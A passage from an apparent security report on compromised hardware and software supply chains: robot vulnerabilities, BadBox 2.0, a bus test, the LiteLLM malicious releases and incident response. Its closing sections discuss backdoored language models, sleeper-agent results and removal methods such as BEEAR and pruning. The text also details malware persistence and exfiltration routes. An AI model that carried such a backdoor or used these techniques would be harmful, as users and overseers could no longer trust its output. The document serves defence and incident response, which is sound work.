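Makris and Finisterre, with Konstantin Severov, next found a Bluetooth flaw in Unitree's newer Go2 and B2 robot dogs and G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that an infected robot could infect others within Bluetooth range. The researchers contacted Unitree in May 2025, the company stopped replying in July, and the researchers published in September. According to AHA!, every robot of these models with current firmware had the flaw when they published.

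That month, Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, examined a G1 by studying its software, watching it run and analysing its encryption. The robot sent data about its condition to outside servers every five minutes without notifying the user. Unlike the Bluetooth flaw, this function was deliberate, though collecting data is different from giving outsiders control.

*From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes two more flaws in the Go2, which let an attacker run programs with full privileges. In August 2026, Laflamme disclosed another two in the G1 EDU, the research version of the humanoid. One attack began over Bluetooth and relied on a mistake in Unitree's cloud service, which gave a robot's secret key to any Unitree account holder without checking who owned the robot. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*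 (2026) reports that Unitree added the missing check in July. In October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed another critical flaw in the Go2, which attackers were not known to have used.

These later flaws appear to be accidental vulnerabilities, not backdoors. Unitree's response seems to have improved since 2025. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Laflamme praised Unitree's security team for replying quickly, and that new G1 firmware released on 1 September should block his attack, though he has not tested it. But a buyer who inspected a Go2 only in 2025 would have missed the findings of February and October 2026.

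### BadBox 2.0: devices infected before sale

BadBox 2.0 is a criminal network of infected consumer devices, mostly cheap television boxes, tablets and projectors that run an open-source version of Android. HUMAN Security's *Satori Threat Intelligence Disruption* (2025) describes three ways the malware arrived. Some devices had it when they left the seller, some downloaded it when the owner first switched them on, and others received it in apps from unofficial app stores. The criminals used the devices for advertising fraud and sold access to the devices' internet connections, which let other criminals disguise where their traffic came from.

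HUMAN Security estimated in January 2025 that the BadBox 2.0 network included more than 1 million devices, over a third of them in Brazil. Six months later, Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) put the number at over 10 million. The two companies see different parts of the internet, so the figures don't show that the network grew tenfold. Some owners infected their devices by installing an app that contained the malware, so the figures also don't show how many devices were infected before sale.

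The discovery started with the network's servers, not with a suspicious device. HUMAN Security had exposed an earlier version of the network in 2023 and kept watching the servers that remained. In spring 2024 its researchers found new servers, one of which exposed a list of malicious files whose names matched particular device models. They bought those models, switched them on in a laboratory and recorded them contacting the criminals' servers and installing the malware. Owners would have had trouble noticing the malware because the apps that carried it, such as a screen-casting app, worked normally.

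Google's July 2025 lawsuit did not end the operation. In January 2026, Krebs on Security (2026) reported that Google and the FBI were still looking for the people behind it.

### Ruter's test of two electric buses

In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. It ran the tests in underground mines, which blocked outside signals (Fortune, 2025). Like the inverter reports below, this case concerns connected hardware, not AI models, but a buyer could examine a robot in the same way.

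Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the manufacturer Yutong could reach its bus over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card, to update software and run diagnostics. Yutong could also reach the control system for the battery and power supply, so in theory it could stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive updates remotely. The cameras on the buses had no internet connection, so they could not send pictures out. Ruter did not report that Yutong had ever misused its access.

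Yutong replied that controlling its buses remotely was technically impossible. Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* quotes the company as saying that it installs updates only with the operator's approval, and that they affect comfort, displays and diagnostics but not the systems that control the vehicle. This conflicts with Ruter's finding about the power supply. Neither side has published technical records that would settle the matter, such as logs of an update changing the power controls or of a bus rejecting one. Ruter's account deserves more weight because its experts examined the bus and it had no obvious reason to disparage vehicles it already used. However, Ruter said only that a bus could be stopped this way "in theory", and did not report doing it.

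The test also showed that all outside communication with the bus's critical functions passed through one connection, so Ruter could easily isolate the bus. According to Bus-News, removing the SIM card was enough. Ruter began building firewalls and a way to delay incoming signals, so that its staff could inspect an update before it reached a bus. With a delay, a bus can still receive security fixes remotely, which the VDL bus cannot do. Ruter also tightened the security requirements for future purchases.

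### Reports of hidden radios in solar inverters

A solar inverter converts the current from solar panels into the form the grid uses. In May 2025 Reuters reported, in a story carried by TechCentral, that US experts had taken apart some Chinese-made inverters and found communication devices not listed in the product documents. They had also found undocumented parts, including mobile-phone radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Utilities usually put a firewall between an inverter and the internet, which a hidden radio could bypass.

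The Reuters report relied on two unnamed people. They would not identify the manufacturers or say how many devices they had found, and Reuters could not learn how many the experts had examined. The US government had not publicly acknowledged the discoveries. pv magazine (2025), a trade publication, said it could not verify the report. The report included no photographs or part numbers, so nobody else could check the finding on another unit of the same model.

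The Department of Energy did not confirm the discoveries either. It said manufacturers often failed to document what their products could do, possibly without malicious intent. One innocent explanation is that a manufacturer uses the same circuit board in several products and leaves an unused radio in some of them. To rule this out, an investigator would need to know whether the radio had power, a working SIM card and software that used it.

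| Case | Who found it | What outsiders can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go1 tunnel | Two named researchers | The service, which is still on the robots | Whether anyone used it to attack owners |
| BadBox 2.0 | Named security companies | Device models, server addresses and malware samples | Who put the malware on each model |
| Yutong bus | Ruter, a customer | Ruter's summary and Yutong's denial | Whether the access could really stop a bus |
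| Inverters and batteries | Unnamed US experts | Almost nothing | The makers, the number of devices and what the parts did |

### A procedure for testing a sample device

Suppose the coding assistant's owner wants to install cameras that use AI to recognise its employees. It could test them as follows before buying a large number.

1. **Buy at least two units through an ordinary shop.** A dishonest seller who knows about the test could supply clean ones. Having two also lets a tester check whether one device can control another. A researcher who did this with Shark robot vacuums found that a digital certificate from one could send commands to the other, as Modern Robotics & A.I. reports. SharkNinja corrected this on its own servers in July 2026.
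2. **Open one unit and list its parts.** The tester photographs the boards, identifies the chips and looks for antennas and SIM cards that the documents don't mention. This could reveal an undeclared radio, but not a hidden circuit inside a chip that belongs there.
3. **Extract the firmware.** It may be available as an update file, or the tester may have to read it from a memory chip. The tester then looks for services that start automatically, built-in passwords and fixed internet addresses. The Go1's tunnel would have appeared at this step, as would the standard password that its onboard computer used. Some manufacturers encrypt their firmware, in which case the buyer can ask for access or choose another product.
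4. **Record network traffic in isolation.** The device should run for days in a shielded room, connected only to a test network. That network has to imitate the internet or provide a controlled connection, because a service like the Go1's may do nothing without one. Even if the traffic is encrypted, the tester can see where it goes, when and how much. The G1's five-minute reports would have stood out.
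5. **Check how updates work.** The tester finds out who can start an update, which parts it can change, and whether the device rejects altered files and old versions. Blocking the manufacturer's servers shows whether the device still works without them.
6. **Test the AI functions.** The tester shows both cameras the same scenes and compares their pictures with those from another make. If the camera stores its recognition model in a readable form, the checks on model files and weights apply to it too.
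7. **Repeat the checks after each update.** The tester compares the new firmware and traffic with the earlier records, and investigates any new service or address.

The full procedure needs a specialist laboratory and may cost more than a few cameras are worth. For a small purchase, the company can choose an established brand, put the cameras on a separate network and allow connections only to the addresses they need. These network restrictions would have limited the damage from the Go1's tunnel, but they would not stop a device with its own mobile connection.

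### What a dormant function can hide

A recording shows only what the device did during the test. If a hidden function contacts its server once every 30 days, a 14-day recording has a

14 ÷ 30 ≈ 47%

chance of capturing it. If the function waits for a message from outside, or for a date two years away, the chance is zero however carefully the tester works. A device might also stay quiet until it has left the shielded room, for example by waiting for a signal from a real mobile network.

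Inspecting the firmware can reveal some dormant functions, because their code is stored on the device. For example, the Go1's service is still visible on robots that can no longer use it. But even a complete inspection of an unused device would miss the second type of BadBox 2.0 infection, because the malware is not there until the device downloads it. An update can also add malware years later. In these cases, a tester may only be able to find in advance that the device can accept programs from outside, an ability that legitimate devices also need.

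For this reason, Ruter's approach is more useful than trying to prove that a bus contains nothing harmful. Ruter identified what the outside connection could reach and put a control on that connection. This protects the buses against a malicious update that nobody has written yet, provided staff can recognise it.

### Product standards and import rules

ETSI EN 303 645 is a European standard for internet-connected consumer devices. It forbids a shared default password and covers updates, encrypted communication and the protection of stored secrets. It also tells manufacturers to close network interfaces that the device doesn't need, and to document its cameras, microphones and other sensors. The standard is voluntary, but since 29 April 2024 the United Kingdom has had compulsory requirements based on its first three groups of provisions. Manufacturers must avoid easily guessed default passwords,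 publish a contact for reporting flaws, and state how long they will provide security updates.

A device could meet all three UK requirements and still contain a hidden tunnel. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further by requiring manufacturers, from 11 December 2027, to design products that resist unauthorised access and limit the ways an attacker could reach them, and to supply security updates, normally for at least five years. From that date, they must also keep a software bill of materials, though they don't have to publish it. The act's deadlines for reporting flaws and incidents already apply. Most manufacturers will assess their own products, so a dishonest one could leave a backdoor out of its documents. The act doesn't cover buses, which have separate vehicle rules.

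The United States relies on a voluntary label and on import restrictions. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved the label, the Cyber Trust Mark, in March 2024, but UL Solutions, the company chosen to run the programme, withdrew in December 2025. The restrictions work through the Covered List, a register of equipment that cannot get the approval most electronic devices need before sale. The list at first covered particular companies, including the Chinese camera makers Hikvision and Dahua in 2021, but now also covers whole categories of foreign-made equipment (FCC, 2026). The FCC added drones in December 2025, routers in March 2026, and inverters and mobile robots on 28 July 2026.

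| Rule | What it requires | Could a hidden remote-access service pass? |
|---|---|---|
| UK product security rules | No easily guessed default passwords; a contact for reporting flaws; a stated update period | Yes |
| ETSI EN 303 645 | The same, plus secure communication, closed unused interfaces and documented sensors | Only if the assessor missed it |
| Cyber Resilience Act, from December 2027 | Protection against unauthorised access, security updates and a software list | It would break the law, but self-assessment might not reveal it |
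| FCC Covered List | Foreign production rules out approval, unless officials grant an exemption | Yes, in a US-made device or an older approved model |

The July 2026 restrictions apply to new models only. According to an FCC (2026) fact sheet, people may keep using devices they own, shops may still sell models the FCC has already approved, and federal agencies' purchases are unaffected. Manufacturers can apply for exemptions, which the Department of War grants for robots and either that department or the Department of Homeland Security grants for inverters.

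### Evidence on compliance and effect

Many robots appear to fall short of basic security. On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community published a database of known flaws in robots, drones and the AI software that runs them. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., attackers could use 167 of its 255 robot-specific entries (65.5%) over a network without logging in. Only 127 (49.8%) had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of the entries for AI software. Researchers chose which flaws to look for and publish, so the figures don't measure how many robots on sale break any particular rule, but they suggest that buyers should ask how quickly a robot's manufacturer has fixed earlier flaws.

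It is harder to tell whether the rules have made devices safer. The UK's requirements are easy to check, since a regulator can look for a published contact or try a default password, but meeting them might not prevent many attacks. A useful study would compare infection rates for similar devices sold in countries with and without such rules. The BadBox 2.0 devices came from little-known brands, and the rules will probably be weakest against such brands because they may have no office that a regulator can fine.

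The US restrictions have had clearer effects on supply than on security. Touriño Jacobo reported in *US government bans foreign-produced inverters* (2026) that the United States could not make enough inverters for its own market. Less than four weeks later, the FCC exempted some inverters that qualify for a manufacturing tax credit and extended the ban to wired models (Touriño Jacobo, *FCC removes eligible 45X inverters from foreign ban, includes wired ones*, 2026). That same week, Norman reported a separate presidential ban on imports of inverters, transformers and other power equipment considered risky (*Trump bans foreign power equipment over national security risks*, 2026). The European Commission has taken the narrower approach of restricting EU funding for projects that use inverters from "high-risk" vendors, according to *The real cybersecurity debate around chinese inverters is only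 just beginning* (2026).

Like the DeepSeek bans, a ban on devices made in a particular country can exclude suppliers that a foreign government might pressure, but it does little about ordinary security flaws. The Vision 60, a robot dog that the American company Ghost Robotics makes for armed forces and security teams, had a control page that anyone on the robot's own Wi-Fi could use without a password. Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, has reported no fix. An army that bought the Vision 60 to avoid a Chinese robot would still need to test it.

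## Limiting damage and responding to a compromised component

Tests can miss a hidden function in a robot, chip or model, so buyers also have to limit the damage any component could do and plan how to respond if they learn that one is compromised.

### Preparations that work without finding the backdoor

The coding assistant needs permission to read certain repositories and propose changes to them, but not to approve those changes or publish a release. Limiting its account to those permissions reduces the damage that malicious code in a library or harmful tool calls from a backdoored model can do. LiteLLM's experimental agents had far more access than they needed, which is how the October attacker reached every repository. Minimal permissions don't prevent harm the assistant can do within its normal job, such as writing insecure code that a reviewer accepts.

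Separate credentials for each service limit how far a theft spreads, provided the company keeps each key off machines that don't use it. Build machines can hold keys for several services. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) analysed records of 2,188 organisations whose data attackers had collected in March. Of these organisations, 321 had exposed Amazon cloud keys, 309 GitLab tokens and 157 OpenAI keys. The data also included payment keys and tokens for publishing packages. Separate keys don't stop a router operator from copying the requests themselves.

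Restricting a server to approved addresses makes it harder for malicious code to send out stolen data or fetch more malware. The October malware sent its data to an eight-day-old domain that imitated LiteLLM's own, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*. This restriction would have blocked that transfer. But the malware's second component looked up its server's address in a file on GitHub, which most software companies allow. In March, SOCRadar reports, malware that could not reach the attackers' server created a public repository in the victim's own GitHub account and uploaded the data there. As in the tests of malicious routers, attacks designed to use approved sites can get past such a filter. An approved router can also still read and change whatever passes through it.

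Isolated execution means running the assistant's commands in a container or virtual machine that cannot reach the company's other systems. This keeps malicious code and harmful tool calls from affecting those systems, unless the container holds a powerful credential. The March malware looked for access tokens to Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines. With a token, it read secrets throughout the system and tried to start containers with full privileges on every machine. Isolation also does not protect against insecure code once a programmer copies it into a product.

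After an attack, logs help the company find out which machines ran a bad release and which model wrote which code. The company should send them to a separate system where the assistant's account cannot delete entries. Cornelißen relays LiteLLM's warning that restarting containers and clearing temporary folders can erase traces on the machine itself. The October malware encrypted what it sent, so even a complete network log would show that data left but not which secrets it contained. A router that copies requests on its own servers leaves no trace in the customer's logs.

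### Responding to a malicious library release

Suppose the company learns at 14:00 UTC that the newest release of the library that loads its model is malicious and behaves like LiteLLM 1.107.0. According to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the October upload, or by about 16:10. With so little time, one group of employees should revoke credentials while another deals with the machines.

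1. Find the affected machines. The AIBOM and lock files show where the company uses the library, and build logs can reveal temporary machines that installed the release and no longer exist. The search should include other packages that install the library as a dependency. Engineers should look for the release's folder and startup files with tools that don't use Python. The usual command for checking a version, "pip show", starts Python and therefore runs the malware again. SOCRadar's checklist for the March releases nevertheless recommends it.
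2. Disconnect those machines from the network but leave them switched on. The October malware tried to fetch new code every hour, so disconnecting a machine prevents the next download.
3. Preserve the evidence. An investigator copies the memory and disks, keeps the malicious package, and exports cloud and network logs before the services delete them.
4. Rebuild from a known version. The engineers create new machines from clean images and install a release whose hash they recorded before the attack. They also clear package caches, which can survive a rebuild. LiteLLM recommended version 1.106.2 in October, but only as a temporary measure. It planned to disclose on 27 October a vulnerability that its enterprise release already fixed, so users of the public version would soon need another update.
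5. Revoke every credential that the affected machines could reach, working from a clean machine. These include SSH keys, browser passwords, database passwords and logins for AI tools, even if they have nothing to do with the library. Credentials that can publish software or create other credentials come first. Keys for AI providers should follow quickly, because Jensen and Wang found that the October attacker mainly looked for those in LiteLLM's other internal systems.
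6. Look for later misuse. LiteLLM advises Amazon customers to search their cloud logs for identity checks by the machine's role around the time of installation, and for use of that role's credentials from elsewhere. The company should also look for unfamiliar repositories, releases of its own software that nobody planned, and unexplained AI bills. Wiz linked the October attempts to "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI services on stolen accounts and leave the owners to pay.

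The company should put new credentials only on rebuilt machines, because malware on an infected one would steal them too. It also has to revoke all the old ones. Aqua Security, which makes the Trivy scanner, replaced its credentials on 1 March after a theft, but not all at the same time. SOCRadar reports that the attacker may have seen the new ones. On 19 March the criminal group TeamPCP used the remaining access to compromise Trivy, which later gave it access to LiteLLM.

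### Why uninstalling the library is not enough

*Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, a Microsoft analysis by Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026), describes how the October malware ran from Python's startup files. Uninstalling LiteLLM with pip, Python's package installer, could therefore restart the theft, as could running "pip show". GitGuardian (2026), which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, warns that the startup files could remain after the package is gone.

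Singh found that the October release also started a background process. Deleting files from the disk does not stop a process already in memory. The GitHub account that held a copy of the attacker's server address has since disappeared, but an infected machine may already have downloaded other programs. The March malware installed a separate system service. The UAE Cyber Security Council told organisations to delete this service by hand and to check for unauthorised containers.

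SOCRadar's last record of stolen data dates from 20:09 UTC on 24 March, about seven hours after PyPI quarantined LiteLLM. This fits malware still running on infected machines, although an installation from a cached copy could produce the same record. A stolen key works until someone revokes it, even after the package is quarantined.

### What the March theft exposed

In August 2026 several security companies published counts of the organisations whose data appeared in the stolen files. These counts measure different things, though news reports often treated them as the number of LiteLLM's victims.

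| Figure | Original source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 433,909 | Hudson Rock | Files in a stolen 153-gigabyte archive |
| 118,829 | Hudson Rock | Sets of data from build machines that it linked to an organisation |
| 2,488 | Hudson Rock | Corporate domains linked to those sets |
| More than 2,500 | CloudSEK (2026) | Organisations "potentially" affected |
| 434,000 | CloudSEK | "Software pipelines", probably files |

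CloudSEK's figure for pipelines is almost identical to Hudson Rock's figure for files. One pipeline can leave many files, so the true number of pipelines is probably much lower.

SOCRadar found that attackers had begun collecting data from 2,085 of the 2,188 organisations in its records (95%) before 24 March, the day of LiteLLM's malicious releases. The earliest record is from 19 March, 18 minutes after the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy. At most 103 organisations therefore first lost data on 24 March, though some of the others may have lost more that day. This makes GitGuardian's description of 2,488 organisations and "one 40-minute window" misleading. PyPI also has evidence that the releases were available for longer than 40 minutes.

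An organisation's presence in the data does not prove that anyone used its credentials. The Hacker News (2026) explains that a high-confidence match in CloudSEK's public database is a claim only about whose systems a file came from. This can be hard to determine. GitGuardian notes that in one case an email address pointed to the broadcaster SiriusXM, but the breach was at its subsidiary AdsWizz. Many files contain working passwords but nothing that identifies their owner, so a company that ran a malicious release should revoke its keys even if it does not find its name in the database.

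Confirmed misuse is much rarer in the published record. SOCRadar reports that the security company Sophos confirmed at least one ransomware attack that used credentials from TeamPCP. It adds that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, traced the compromise of a European Commission cloud account to the same campaign with high confidence. The attackers took about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data, but they got in through Trivy, not LiteLLM. In a follow-up, Hudson Rock argues that the stolen files help explain other recent ransomware attacks. Finding a victim's keys in the files makes that plausible, but the attackers could have got in another way.

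Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the October release, including automated copies by mirrors and caches. Martin reported on 26 October that no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. However, the attacker did try to use stolen cloud credentials.

### Responding to a suspected model backdoor

If a test suggests that the downloaded model has a backdoor, the company should stop using it and keep the files, their hashes and the prompts that caused the behaviour. It needs to assume that credentials were stolen only if the model could reach them through tool calls. It also has to review what the model has already produced, because replacing the model does not repair insecure code already in the company's products. Reviewers could start with code that handles logins and payments, and with any request that contained the suspected trigger.

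The company then has four options for the assistant.

| Option | When it can work | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier version | The backdoor arrived in a later release or an adapted copy | Loss of later improvements |
| Train the model further | The training reaches the hidden behaviour | Computing time, and some risk to ordinary performance |
| Prune neurons | The backdoor depends on neurons that ordinary tasks hardly use | Possible loss of accuracy |
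| Replace the model | The new model does not share the poisoned ancestor or data | Repeating the fine-tuning and all the tests |

Ordinary further training has a poor record of removing backdoors, as the sleeper-agent experiments showed. *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a more targeted method that did better. It looks for a change to the model's internal representation of a prompt that causes unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to behave safely despite that change. This reduced the success rate of one group of backdoors from over 95% to below 1%, and the success rate of a backdoor for writing malicious code from 47% to 0%. The researchers found no meaningful loss of usefulness. The defender does not need to know the trigger but has to specify which behaviour is unwanted, which is difficult if the backdoor's purpose is unknown.

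Pruning removes neurons that are rarely active on clean inputs. In *Fine-Pruning* (2018), Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg showed that an attacker who expects this can move the backdoor into neurons the model needs for ordinary work. They therefore combined pruning with further training. In the best cases, this cut the attack's success rate to 0% while ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.4%. They tested small networks for recognising faces, speech and traffic signs, so the loss of accuracy in a modern language model could be quite different.

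A buyer can't infer from these results how often removal would succeed on a model from a public hub, because the researchers already knew about the backdoors they were removing. If the buyer knows the trigger, it can test the repair. If 300 varied prompts containing the trigger produced no misbehaviour, the 3 ÷ n rule would put the backdoor's remaining success rate on such prompts below about 1%. If the buyer doesn't know the trigger, it can't tell whether the backdoor is gone or its tests just no longer activate it.

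For the coding assistant, replacing the model is usually better than repairing it, because other free models exist and the company has to repeat its tests after any repair anyway. The company should use the AIBOM to avoid a replacement adapted from the same original model. A developer that has spent millions on training its own model has more reason to try to remove the backdoor.

### Who must be told, and when

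Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting in their products, and severe incidents that affect the products' security. The requirement covers software and connected devices on the EU market, including those on sale before that date. Manufacturers must report to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must also inform affected users.

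| Rule | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of the products it covers | A first warning within 24 hours of becoming aware and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix is available for an exploited vulnerability, or one month after the fuller notice for an incident |
| General Data Protection Regulation | Organisations responsible for personal data | 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. Those at high risk must also hear without undue delay |
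| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Normally within 15 days of learning of a serious incident, and sooner for deaths or disruption of critical infrastructure |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones | Without undue delay after a serious incident |

The company that owns the coding assistant uses it only internally, so the company is not the assistant's manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act, but it does sell other software. An incident counts as severe if it could lead to malicious code in a product, so the company may have to report a stolen publishing key before anyone misuses it. The company has 24 hours from becoming aware of the incident to send the first warning, and should send it even if the investigation has barely started.

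The AI Act is unlikely to require a report from this company. Article 73 will matter in practice only when the rules for high-risk systems begin to apply, from December 2027. Article 55 is already in force, but it binds the developers of the largest models behind the router, not their customers. Neither article requires a report of every backdoor, because both reporting duties apply to serious incidents, which involve harm such as injury, major damage to property or a violation of fundamental rights.

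The company should also notify those it isn't legally required to tell. Model providers can block stolen keys and look for unusual use, and customers may need to replace credentials they have shared with the company. If the company finds a backdoor in a downloaded model, it should tell the model hub as well as the publisher, because the publisher may have planted it.
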